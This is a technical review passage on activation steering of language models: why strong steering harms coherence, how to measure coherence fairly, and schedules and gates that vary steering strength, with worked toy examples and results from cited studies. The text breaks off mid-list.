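# Resampling and backtracking methods for coherent steered text generation

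## Steering a language model and defining the target text

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is. Steering methods change what the model generates without retraining it, for example to keep its answers on one topic or make them less flattering to the user. Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model while it generates. A large change often produces the desired behaviour, but it can also make the text repetitive or incoherent. Sampling methods instead generate several candidates for the whole text or for one stretch of it, then keep, copy or discard each one according to how well it shows the behaviour.

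### Generation one token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens generated so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A sampler draws one token at random according to the probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

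p0(s₁ … s_T) = p0(s₁) · p0(s₂ | s₁) · … · p0(s_T | s₁ … s_T₋₁)

Here p0 is the base model, meaning the model without steering, and its ordinary output is the standard for fluency. Ordinary generation never revises a token after sampling it, so all later text has to fit that token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path through the stack as a residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is always the sum of the original code and the earlier layers' outputs. A layer's contribution stays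 in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication converts the vector into logits.

### Adding a vector to the stream

Because the stream is a running sum, anyone with access to the model's internals can add a term of their own:

h′ = h + αv

The vector h is the stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. They run the model on examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, then subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) uses pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the final answer letter, so that most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. It then adds v at every token position after the user's prompt. Steering is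 fixed when v and α are the same at every generated token. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering towards several values at once, notes that steering takes far less compute than fine-tuning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Steering can have a large effect. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector for the topic of weddings and added it to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The share of completions containing a wedding-related word rose from about 2% without the vector to more than 90% when it was added at the best layer.

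The difficulty is choosing α. Panickssery and colleagues kept to modest values because larger ones degraded the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as α grows, the next-token probabilities approach values that do not depend on the prompt. This happens because transformers rescale the residual stream before computing logits, so αv increasingly outweighs h.

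### Scoring finished texts

Another formulation of the task starts from the finished text and does not refer to activations. It uses a potential φ, a non-negative score that measures how well a complete text shows the behaviour. For example, in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) wanted a tutoring model to use constructions such as "enjoy" followed by an -ing verb, so they wrote short programs that parse a reply and check for the construction. Their potential is 1 if the construction is present and 0 if it is not. A potential can also be graded, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that a review is positive.

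The goal is then to sample from the target distribution, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write as

σ(s) = p0(s) · φ(s) / Z, with Z = Σ p0(s) · φ(s)

The sum runs over all possible texts, so Z is the average potential of the base model's output. Dividing by Z, which depends on the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one. For a yes/no potential, Z is the chance that the base model meets the condition without steering.

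A toy model opens with "The couple" or "The engine", each half the time, and then adds one more word. The condition is that the text contains "married".

| Text | p0 | φ | p0 · φ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The couple married | 0.0198 | 1 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
| The engine married | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| The couple + any other word | 0.4802 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The engine + any other word | 0.4998 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

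The third column of numbers adds up to Z = 0.02. The sensible sentence is 99 times as likely as the silly one under both the base model and σ. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) stresses this property. Conditioning removes the texts that fail and leaves the relative odds among the rest unchanged, so whatever the base model's probabilities encode about grammar, facts or sense carries over to the texts that pass.

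### How far the target lies from the base model

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a distribution p over texts, KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/p0(s)). This is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each text is under p than under p0. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. KL(p‖p0) and KL(p0‖p) generally differ. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. For models that generate token by token, the divergence over whole texts equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*), so a small shift at every token adds up over a long text.

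For a yes/no potential, σ is the closest distribution to the base model among all those that always meet the condition. The proof is short. Let p be any distribution that generates only texts with φ = 1. For each such text σ(s) = p0(s)/Z, which means p0(s) = Z · σ(s), and hence

log(p(s)/p0(s)) = log(p(s)/σ(s)) + log(1/Z)

Averaging both sides over texts drawn from p gives

KL(p‖p0) = KL(p‖σ) + log(1/Z)

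The last term does not depend on p. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when p = σ. Any method that always produces the behaviour must therefore be at least log(1/Z) from the base model, and σ is exactly that far away. Kim and colleagues give this proof. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already stated a more general version, which also covers conditions on averages, such as requiring that half of all texts mention a wedding.

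If Z = 0.02, roughly the rate at which GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings unprompted, then log(1/Z) = log 50 ≈ 3.9 nats. Every text that qualifies becomes 50 times more likely, and every other text gets probability zero. Over a 100-token text, the change averages about 0.04 nats per token.

In practice the change is uneven, which is the main reason to expect better text from σ than from fixed steering. Suppose the text must mention a wedding at least once. After the word appears, every continuation meets the condition, so σ assigns each next token the same probability as the base model does. Fixed steering keeps adding αv until the text ends, even though the condition is already met.

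A fixed push is also the same whether or not the wanted word fits. Suppose that steering multiplies the odds of "married" in the toy model by 10,000 after either opening, by adding 9.2 to its logit. About 90% of texts now contain the word, but 44% of those are "The engine married". The steered model lies 4.5 nats from the base model, farther than σ, even though σ meets the condition every time. (A model that meets it 90% of the time could lie as close as 3.2 nats.) Multiplying the odds by only 100 reduces "The engine married" to about 5% of the texts with "married", but then only 42% of texts contain the word. The example overstates the problem, since a real wedding vector would probably also favour "The couple" as an opening. Still, the limitation is general. Entesari and colleagues point out that their kind of steering, which adds a vector just before the logits, usually cannot produce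 the ideal reweighted distribution.

Their measurements give some idea of the distances in real models. They optimised separate steering vectors for each prompt and token position in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, to raise the score from a model of human preferences. Without any penalty on deviation, the steered model was about 162 nats from the base model, and with their penalty it was about 47. These figures are not directly comparable with 3.9, because the vectors were not fixed, the goal was a score rather than a yes/no condition, and the team measured the divergence along texts from the base model. The results also give a reason not to treat KL as a measure of coherence, since in the team's main experiments the penalised method scored close to unsteered sampling on repetition and relevance to the prompt.

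Closeness to the base model does not guarantee good text either. σ can multiply a text's probability by at most 1/Z, which is 50 when Z = 0.02. A base model that garbles one text in 1,000 could then yield garbled text up to 5% of the time, if φ accepts all the garbled texts, as an imperfect classifier might.

### Why the target is hard to sample

To draw from σ one token at a time, a sampler would have to multiply the base model's probability for each candidate token by the average potential of all the texts that could follow. In the toy model, that average is 0.0396 after "The couple" and 0.0004 after "The engine", which is why σ opens with "The couple" 99% of the time. Real texts have too many possible continuations to average over directly. Kim and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then for some base models and easily checked conditions, no efficient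 token-by-token model reproduces σ.

The obvious way to enforce a condition on the text is masking, which bars at each step any token that would immediately break the condition. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which masking fails. Asked to continue "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters, the model produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Masking allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, but the text then had no natural continuation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) attributes such dead ends to the way masking rescales the probabilities of single tokens, which can distort the distribution over whole texts.

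*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the KL divergence from the base model caused by masking. For a single step it is log(1/Z), where Z is the base model's total probability for the permitted tokens, and the paper adds up the steps. In the toy model, masking leaves the first word's probabilities unchanged and then forces "married". The divergence is 3.2 nats after "The couple" and 7.8 after "The engine", an average of 5.5 compared with 3.9 for σ, and half the output is "The engine married". Meeting the condition every time is therefore not enough to keep text coherent, and the probabilities of the early tokens have to change too.

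The practical question is whether sampling methods can get close enough to σ, with an acceptable amount of computation, to enforce a behaviour at inference time without the loss of coherence that strong steering causes, and whether they do this better than steering with a varying or gated push. In the grammar experiments, sampling towards the target raised the share of replies with the required construction from 58% to as much as 98% in a model with half a billion parameters. This is encouraging, but the case is easy because a base rate of 58% corresponds to only about 0.5 nats, and a program can check grammar more reliably than it can check a quality such as honesty.

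Two families of methods keep the steering vector but limit how much it is applied. The first adjusts the steering strength α as the text is generated. For instance, *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the largest candidate α that keeps the next-token distribution within a set KL divergence of the unsteered one. The second, gating, turns steering on or off for each token. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) applies a similar rule to whole prompts, weakening or switching off steering where its contrasting examples offer little guidance.

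The sampling families work on the text. Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the base model until one passes. If each draw passes with probability Z, this takes 1/Z draws on average, or 50 when Z = 0.02. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of texts and returns the highest-scoring one. Particle filtering (sequential Monte Carlo) grows several partial texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo guides that choice with a twist function, which estimates the potential of an unfinished text's completions. Backtracking deletes recent tokens when a text goes wrong and generates them again. A hybrid method uses a steered model to propose tokens in a particle filter and weights the results to correct for the difference between the steered model and the target.

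## How fixed activation steering damages coherence, and how to measure it

Fixed steering is the baseline that any other method has to beat. To judge whether another method avoids the loss of coherence that fixed steering causes, we need to know how that loss arises and which measurements detect it.

### Activations outside the normal range

The later layers of a transformer learn to process the activations that its earlier layers produce on ordinary text. These activations occupy only a small region, called the activation manifold, of the space of possible vectors. Adding the steering vector αv moves the residual stream in a straight line, and a long enough move takes it off the manifold, to activations that the later layers did not learn to process. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the steering vector often needs to be about as long as the activation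 itself, or longer.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) measures how steering strength affects coherence using pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities gives the model's preference for the concept. Their sum, which the paper calls utility, indicates coherence, because a model that no longer produces sensible answers assigns little probability to either. As steering strength increased, preference rose roughly in proportion and then levelled off, while utility declined from a peak near zero strength. Past some point, extra strength therefore reduces coherence and adds almost no preference. The curves had much the same shape when the team scaled up weight changes learned by fine-tuning, so the trade-off is not specific to steering vectors.

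Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to distance from the manifold. Their model assumes this, though the curves they derive from it fit the data well. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shift by αv will practically never land on another of them. This holds at any non-zero strength, including weak ones that leave the text fluent, so leaving the set of natural activations cannot by itself be what breaks the text. If the manifold account is right, coherence depends on how far steering moves the activation from the manifold.

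Coherence also depends on where the vector is added. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspect that a vector computed from the residual stream carries a lot of unrelated information, since the stream collects the output of every earlier layer, and that steering amplifies this noise along with the behaviour. They found three attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that account for much of a model's persona, and steered only those. This gave the best trade-off between persona and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered six personas, two models and both directions of steering. Some of the damage therefore comes from a poorly chosen vector and location, so a fair baseline for other methods should choose both well.

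### Probability concentrating on a few tokens

The effect on the next token is easiest to follow in the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse. It has no layers, each concept is a separate set of tokens, and training has reproduced the data's probabilities exactly. For each token z they define a log-odds score M(z). This is the average log-probability of z in the contexts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability in those that do not. It follows from their set-up that steering by a difference-of-means vector reweights the tokens like this:

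p_α(z) ∝ p0(z) · exp(α · M(z))

Suppose that a text so far reads "They talked about the" and that only three continuations are possible. The numbers are invented.

| Strength α | "game" (M = 0) | "ceremony" (M = 2) | "wedding" (M = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

As α increases, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the current distribution. That average also rises with α, so "ceremony" gains at first, peaks at about 32% near α = 1.1, and then loses probability to "wedding". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token's probability rises and then falls in this way. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than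 tokens within it, so there is a range of α in which the concept is already favoured but can still be expressed in several ways. The location of the peak varies with the context, which is a reason to adjust the strength as the text develops.

The same analysis shows that near α = 0, steering raises the model's cross-entropy (its average negative log-probability for the correct next token) by α² times half the variance of M. Any non-zero strength therefore increases cross-entropy, and doubling a small strength quadruples the increase.

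The team checked these predictions on eleven language models and found the predicted bumps. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shape around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths. The plateau fits their result that next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt as steering strength grows. At α = 200, the likeliest next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A model in this state draws from nearly the same short list of tokens at every position, whatever it has just written, so it tends to repeat itself.

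From this they derive a two-step rule for choosing α:

1. Find the largest strength α* at which the model has not clearly degenerated, meaning that probability has not piled up on a few tokens and the output still depends on the prompt. Search only between 0 and α*.
2. Within that range, choose the strength that makes the concept most frequent while some measure of quality stays within a set budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

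The rule narrows the search but doesn't specify how to measure quality. Cross-entropy on web text takes little compute, but it measures how well the steered model predicts text by other writers, while users will read text that the model generates.

### The inverted U

In the simplified model, the total probability of the target concept only increases with steering strength, but finished texts follow this pattern less closely. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as pirates, public figures, formatting habits and forms of misconduct such as deception. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from 200 examples, added it at layer 15, and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance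 to the question, in separate calls.

As steering strength increased, the behaviour score rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily towards zero. A minority of behaviours, mostly matters of format, benefited from stronger steering. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steering averages cover a wide range of strengths, probably including some that nobody would use in practice, so a well-tuned α should do better.

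The peak also depends on the behaviour. Steering slightly outscored prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but did far worse on public figures (51.4 against 89.1), where the model needs facts as well as a manner of speaking. Bas and Novak could not predict from the vector how well steering would work. The gap between a behaviour's positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.045), so the strength has to be tuned by generating text and scoring it.

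The fall on the far side of the U is partly a side effect of incoherence, since incoherent text cannot express much. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that at some steering strengths the most likely token was a punctuation mark, the output degenerated, and the concept appeared less often than their theory predicts. Izawa and colleagues show this process in a series of answers from Qwen2.5-7B. They asked it how to recycle household items, instructed it to be funny, and added a humour vector at increasing strengths. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers.

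| Strength α | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The humour score peaked at a steering strength that cut coherence by 33 points. At a strength of 2.5, the answer was almost entirely the word "like" repeated, yet it still scored 55.9 for humour. A behaviour score alone would therefore have made this incoherent text look partly successful.

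Model size affects how severe the damage is. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares simple prompting with steering by individual features of a model's activations, and rates coherence on a five-point scale. Steering lowered coherence from 4.6 to 2.2 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 4.9 to 3.9 in a 70-billion-parameter one.

### Measurements that miss the damage

Many studies check a steered model with general benchmarks or perplexity. Izawa and colleagues compared these measures with coherence scores as they increased the steering strength. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the model's prose was incoherent. This is probably because multiple-choice answers are too short for errors to compound. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions about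 its form, declined modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed.

Perplexity gave mixed results. It measures how surprising a text is to the base model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p0(s_t | prompt, s₁ … s_t₋₁) )

In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity worsened by similar amounts whether steering amplified a persona or suppressed it, although amplifying it destroyed coherence much sooner. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity roughly tracked coherence. How well perplexity warns of incoherence therefore depends on the model.

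Perplexity can score incoherent text too well and coherent text too badly. If the base model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. In a text that keeps repeating itself, each repeated word may have a probability of 0.9, which lowers the perplexity to 1.1 and makes the repetition look more fluent than the sentence. A coherent answer in the voice of a pirate can have a high perplexity because the model gives plain English a higher probability, so the metric penalises the answer for showing the desired behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reduces this second error. It scores each steered response with the unsteered model under a system prompt that asks for the desired behaviour, then compares the result with the score of that model's own response to the same prompt.

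Counting repeated phrases detects loops directly. A common measure divides the number of different adjacent word pairs in a text by the total number of pairs. "Like you like you like you" has five pairs but only two different ones, a ratio of 0.4. The ratio falls as texts get longer, so it is only comparable between texts of similar length. A random jumble of words can also get a perfect score. Computing the same ratio across answers to different prompts measures diversity. This can reveal that a model gives the same fluent paragraph to every prompt, which the ratio within each text would miss.

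Response length is also worth recording, because per-token averages such as perplexity do not measure it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method for steering towards compassion lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, while two others kept them at or below the normal length.

A language model acting as judge can assess what these formulas cannot, such as whether an answer makes sense as a reply to the question. Izawa and colleagues use a prompt that defines 0 as text that is not even valid English, 50 as rambling, and 100 as a clear understanding of the question with no hallucinations or confusion. When the target behaviour is hallucination, the last condition lowers the coherence score of any successful response. To validate the judge, the team asked three people to pick the more coherent answer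 in each of 60 pairs, and they agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time. However, each pair set an answer scoring above 80 against one scoring between 10 and 30, so the check supports the judge's ability to spot collapse but offers little assurance about a difference between, say, 78 and 84.

### Designing a fair test

No single measure covers all these failures, so a sound test of coherence combines a judge's score with perplexity, repetition within texts, diversity across them, and length. Relevance should be scored separately, since a steered model can write fluently about the wrong thing.

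The behaviour score should come from a classifier or judge that took no part in the steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), for example, uses one judge both to select the responses that train its steering modules and to evaluate the results on personas, so that judge's quirks can carry over into the scores. The risk is greater for methods that use a classifier to select texts during generation. Suppose that 2% of the base model's texts show the behaviour, and that the classifier accepts all of those along with 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, it would accept 200 that show the behaviour and 98 that don't. The same classifier would score the accepted texts as 100% successful, but only about 67% of them show the behaviour.

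Averages can also hide how often a method fails. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5, the two ends of the scale. Steering usually either worked completely or had no effect, so the mean described few responses. A mean coherence score of 80 could likewise come from responses that all score 80, or from a set in which one in five is gibberish and the rest are perfect. Reporting the share of responses that show the behaviour and stay above a coherence floor avoids both problems.

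### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Steering strengths aren't directly comparable across methods. Doubling the length of the steering vector v has the same effect as doubling the strength α, and methods apply their vectors at different layers and positions. Two methods tested at α = 2 may therefore steer the model by very different amounts. The invented scores below illustrate the problem.

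| Strength α | A: behaviour | A: coherence | B: behaviour | B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 90 | 20 | 94 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 45 | 65 | 80 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 75 | 70 |

Testing only at α = 2 would favor A by 70 to 45, while testing only at α = 4 would favor B by 75 to 60. Both tests would compare texts that differ in coherence. When coherence is equal, B is better at all three levels considered here. It leads by 45 to 35 at a coherence of 90 and by 75 to 70 at a coherence of 70. A has no measured score at 80, but the midpoint between its scores at 90 and 70 is 52.5, compared with 65 for B.

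Heyman and Vandeputte automate this comparison with a binary search. For each method they:

1. start with a range of strengths from 0 to 10 and a target for average coherence, such as 80;
2. generate responses at the midpoint of the range and have the judge score them;
3. move the bottom of the range up to the midpoint if coherence is above the target, and otherwise move the top down to it;
4. repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01 or a set number of steps has passed;
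5. take the two results whose coherence lies just above and just below the target, and interpolate the behaviour score between them.

Suppose the search tries only strengths of 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.875 and 1.5625. At 1.25, coherence is 84 and the behaviour score is 60. At 1.5625, coherence is 76 and the behaviour score is 70. The target coherence of 80 is halfway between 84 and 76, so the method's score is halfway between 60 and 70, which is 65. The search relies on coherence falling as strength rises, as it did in Bas and Novak's experiments. Narrowing the range from 10 to below 0.01 takes ten halvings. With 20 questions and 10 responses to each, as in the persona tests, this requires about 2,000 responses per method and persona.

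The ranking of steering methods can depend on the coherence level at which they are compared. Heyman and Vandeputte tested two fixed vectors at a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, one computed as a difference of means and one trained to make successful prompted responses more likely. At a coherence of 80, the difference of means scored 74.8 on the target personas and the trained vector scored 70.9. At the higher coherence that ordinary prompting achieved, the difference of means scored 34.8, the trained vector 52.3, and prompting 71.6. The 74.8 is not comparable with prompting's 71.6 because it was measured at lower coherence. At equal coherence, the difference of means scored less than half as high as prompting.

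A procedure that takes less compute tests a fixed list of strengths and reports the best behaviour score among those that stay above a quality floor. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, does this with floors of 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and format. The result depends on the spacing of the strengths and on the floor. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) normally requires 85 out of 100 for both fluency and adherence to the prompt, but also tests other floors. On a test of emotions, raising the floor from 75 to 90 cut 94 percentage points from the increase achieved by contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means method from the Llama 2 experiments. SEA, a much weaker method, lost nothing because the quality of its text stayed well above the floor. A stricter floor thus narrows the lead of strong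 methods over weak ones.

Izawa and colleagues average over a range of coherence floors so that a method's result depends less on any single one. For each floor from 80 up to the highest level that all the methods can reach, they take the method's best available behaviour score, and they report the mean of these scores. Plotting the whole curve of behaviour against coherence gives more information, and it also works for methods that have no steering strength, such as rejection sampling or a particle filter. For these, the number of candidates can replace α, as long as the plot also shows how much compute each point takes.

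## Varying steering strength and choosing which tokens to steer

Schedules vary the steering strength α, and gates choose which tokens to steer. Both methods need to generate only one text, and both try to avoid steering unnecessarily when the text already shows the behaviour, as fixed steering does.

A small optimization problem shows why uneven steering could help. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) assumes that steering step t with strength α_t adds s_t · α_t to the behaviour and lowers quality by ½ · c_t · α_t². The squared term is consistent with the earlier result that doubling a small strength quadruples the rise in cross-entropy. For a given total effect, the quality loss is then smallest when α_t is proportional to s_t/c_t. For example, a text might have four tokens with c = 1 and gains s of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and need a total effect of 4.

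| Plan | Strengths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 |
| Best schedule | 1.2, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Gate that picks the first token | 1.33, 0, 0, 0 | 0.89 |
| Gate that picks the second token | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 8.00 |

A gate that selects the right tokens to steer does almost as well as the best schedule, but one that selects the wrong tokens incurs four times the penalty of steering every token. If s_t/c_t is the same at every token, fixed steering is the best schedule.

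Zhou and colleagues tested concentrated steering on diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In one model, MDLM, half of a text's topic had formed after 2% of the steps, and half of its sentiment after 23%. Concentrating the steering on the steps where each attribute forms gave an average classifier confidence of 89.1% and a perplexity of 59.7, compared with 89.5% and 86.3 for uniform steering. Unsteered text had a perplexity of 46.0. Across four models, concentrated steering produced better text in 82.2% of comparisons at equal control. At equal quality, however, it gave stronger control in only 46.7%, so the two schedules may offer similar trade-offs between control and quality over part of their range. The timings don't apply to models that write each token once, but the argument for concentrating a limited amount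 of steering does.

### Lowering the strength over time

The simplest schedules depend only on the position t, where t = 0 is the last token of the prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare three of them:

- linear decay: α_t = α₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0)
- exponential decay: α_t = α₀ · exp(−t/τ)
- steered prefix: α_t = α₀ for t < n, and 0 afterwards

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) instead uses a power law, α_t = α₀ / (1 + ωt)^k, which drops steeply at first. The table gives the strength as a share of α₀. Zhu and Zhu set τ to 128, and the other settings are illustrative.

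| Schedule | t = 4 | t = 10 | t = 50 | t = 150 | Sum over 200 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Exponential, τ = 128 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 102 |
| Linear, K = 100 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 50.5 |
| Prefix, n = 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Power law, ω = 1, k = 3 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.2 |

Xie reduced the steering strength during generation because constant steering made the model repeat single words, such as "Since Since Since". The steering vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. On maths problems, the steering weight started at 400 to 600 and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. This was enough to start a step-by-step solution, which the model then continued with almost no steering. For instructions such as writing entirely in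 lower case, Xie kept the weight constant. Such instructions apply to every word, so they are harder to enforce with steering that fades.

### Steering only the first few tokens

With n = 1, Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering changes only the activation of the last prompt token. The effect can persist in two ways. The model's attention heads use stored activations from earlier positions, including the altered one, when processing later tokens. The first generated words also become context, so a reply that begins with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

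A stronger push at one position can partly replace a weaker push at many. Suppose that an attention head gives position i the weight a_i, and that the steered positions form a set S. To imitate a push of strength λ at every position in S, a push at position j alone needs the strength

β* = λ · (Σ a_i over S) / a_j

If an attention head gives the last prompt token a weight of 0.10 and each of four later tokens 0.05, the weights sum to 0.30, so steering only the last prompt token has to be three times as strong to match steering all five. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. Zhu and Zhu compared steering one token with steering 128 on OLMo 3 7B, and the predicted strength gave the smallest average mismatch of the strengths they tried. The formula covers only one head at one moment and doesn't determine which strength is best for behaviour, so they tuned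 that by experiment.

Their main test used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment, writing politely, ending a maths solution with the answer in a LaTeX box, and ending one with the answer in plain text. They tried both vector addition and COAST, which rotates an activation towards the steering direction without changing its length. For each set-up, they used 50 tuning examples to choose the layer and strength that maximised the target behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy. They measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, or on the maths problems themselves.

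Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the behaviour that full steering produced, and it generally preserved more accuracy. On OLMo 3 7B, which was tested at several strengths for each duration, steering a short prefix gave a better trade-off than full steering, so the advantage doesn't come from using too high a strength for full steering. In the format tasks, the steered token could come thousands of tokens before the final answer and still affect how the model wrote it.

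Full steering sometimes gave stronger control. On OLMo 3 7B, other schedules, including the two decays, sometimes did too, but none of them consistently improved both control and accuracy. Steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one but reduced accuracy somewhat. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was stronger on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that an instruction to use plain text has to overcome models' existing tendency to box their answers.

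These results measure capability more than coherence. The judge counted unintelligible responses as failures, but neither the judge nor the accuracy tests scored fluency, and MMLU accuracy barely moved in Izawa and colleagues' experiments even when the prose had broken down. There is still reason to expect fluent text from steering only a short prefix, because the model generates nearly every token without direct steering. For the same reason, a steered prefix is a natural proposal for a particle filter.

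### Setting the strength from the text so far

A schedule based on position cannot tell whether the behaviour has appeared yet. Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena, Sarti and Nissim proposed in 2024, measures how far steering would move the next token. As Zhu and Zhu describe it, the method does the following at each token:

1. Compute the next-token distribution without steering, and again with a strong trial push of strength α_max.
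2. For each distribution, find the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, then merge the two sets.
3. Rescale both distributions over the merged set so that each adds up to one.
4. Set α_t = min(KL(unsteered‖steered), α_max) and generate the token with that strength.

In the earlier example, a push of strength 2 changed the probabilities of "game", "ceremony" and "wedding" from 90%, 9% and 1% to 2.5%, 13.8% and 83.7%. If the merged set contains all three words, the divergence is about 3.1, so the cap reduces the strength to 2. If steering later in the text would only raise "ceremony" from 80% to 85% against a single alternative, the divergence is 0.009 and steering nearly stops.

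The rule is based on the assumption that a large shift means the behaviour is still missing. It therefore steers most strongly where steering distorts the model's predictions most, whereas *Neural Procedural Memory* uses KL divergence to cap that distortion. A small shift can mean either that the text already shows the behaviour or that the vector is ineffective at that point. The method can also require three passes through the model per token instead of one.

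Reading the activation directly takes far less computation. Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT), another rule that Zhu and Zhu tested, does this with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activation how strongly the text shows the behaviour. With their settings, the steering strength is 12 × (1 − the probe's score), so it is 1.2 when the score is 0.9 and 9.6 when the score is 0.2.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* introduces two rules that also skip tokens already on target. Both start from the projection ρ = ⟨h, v̂⟩, which measures how far the activation h extends along the steering direction v̂, a vector of length one. A classifier trained on examples with and without the behaviour supplies a threshold m. If ρ is at least m, neither rule changes anything. Below m, they act as follows:

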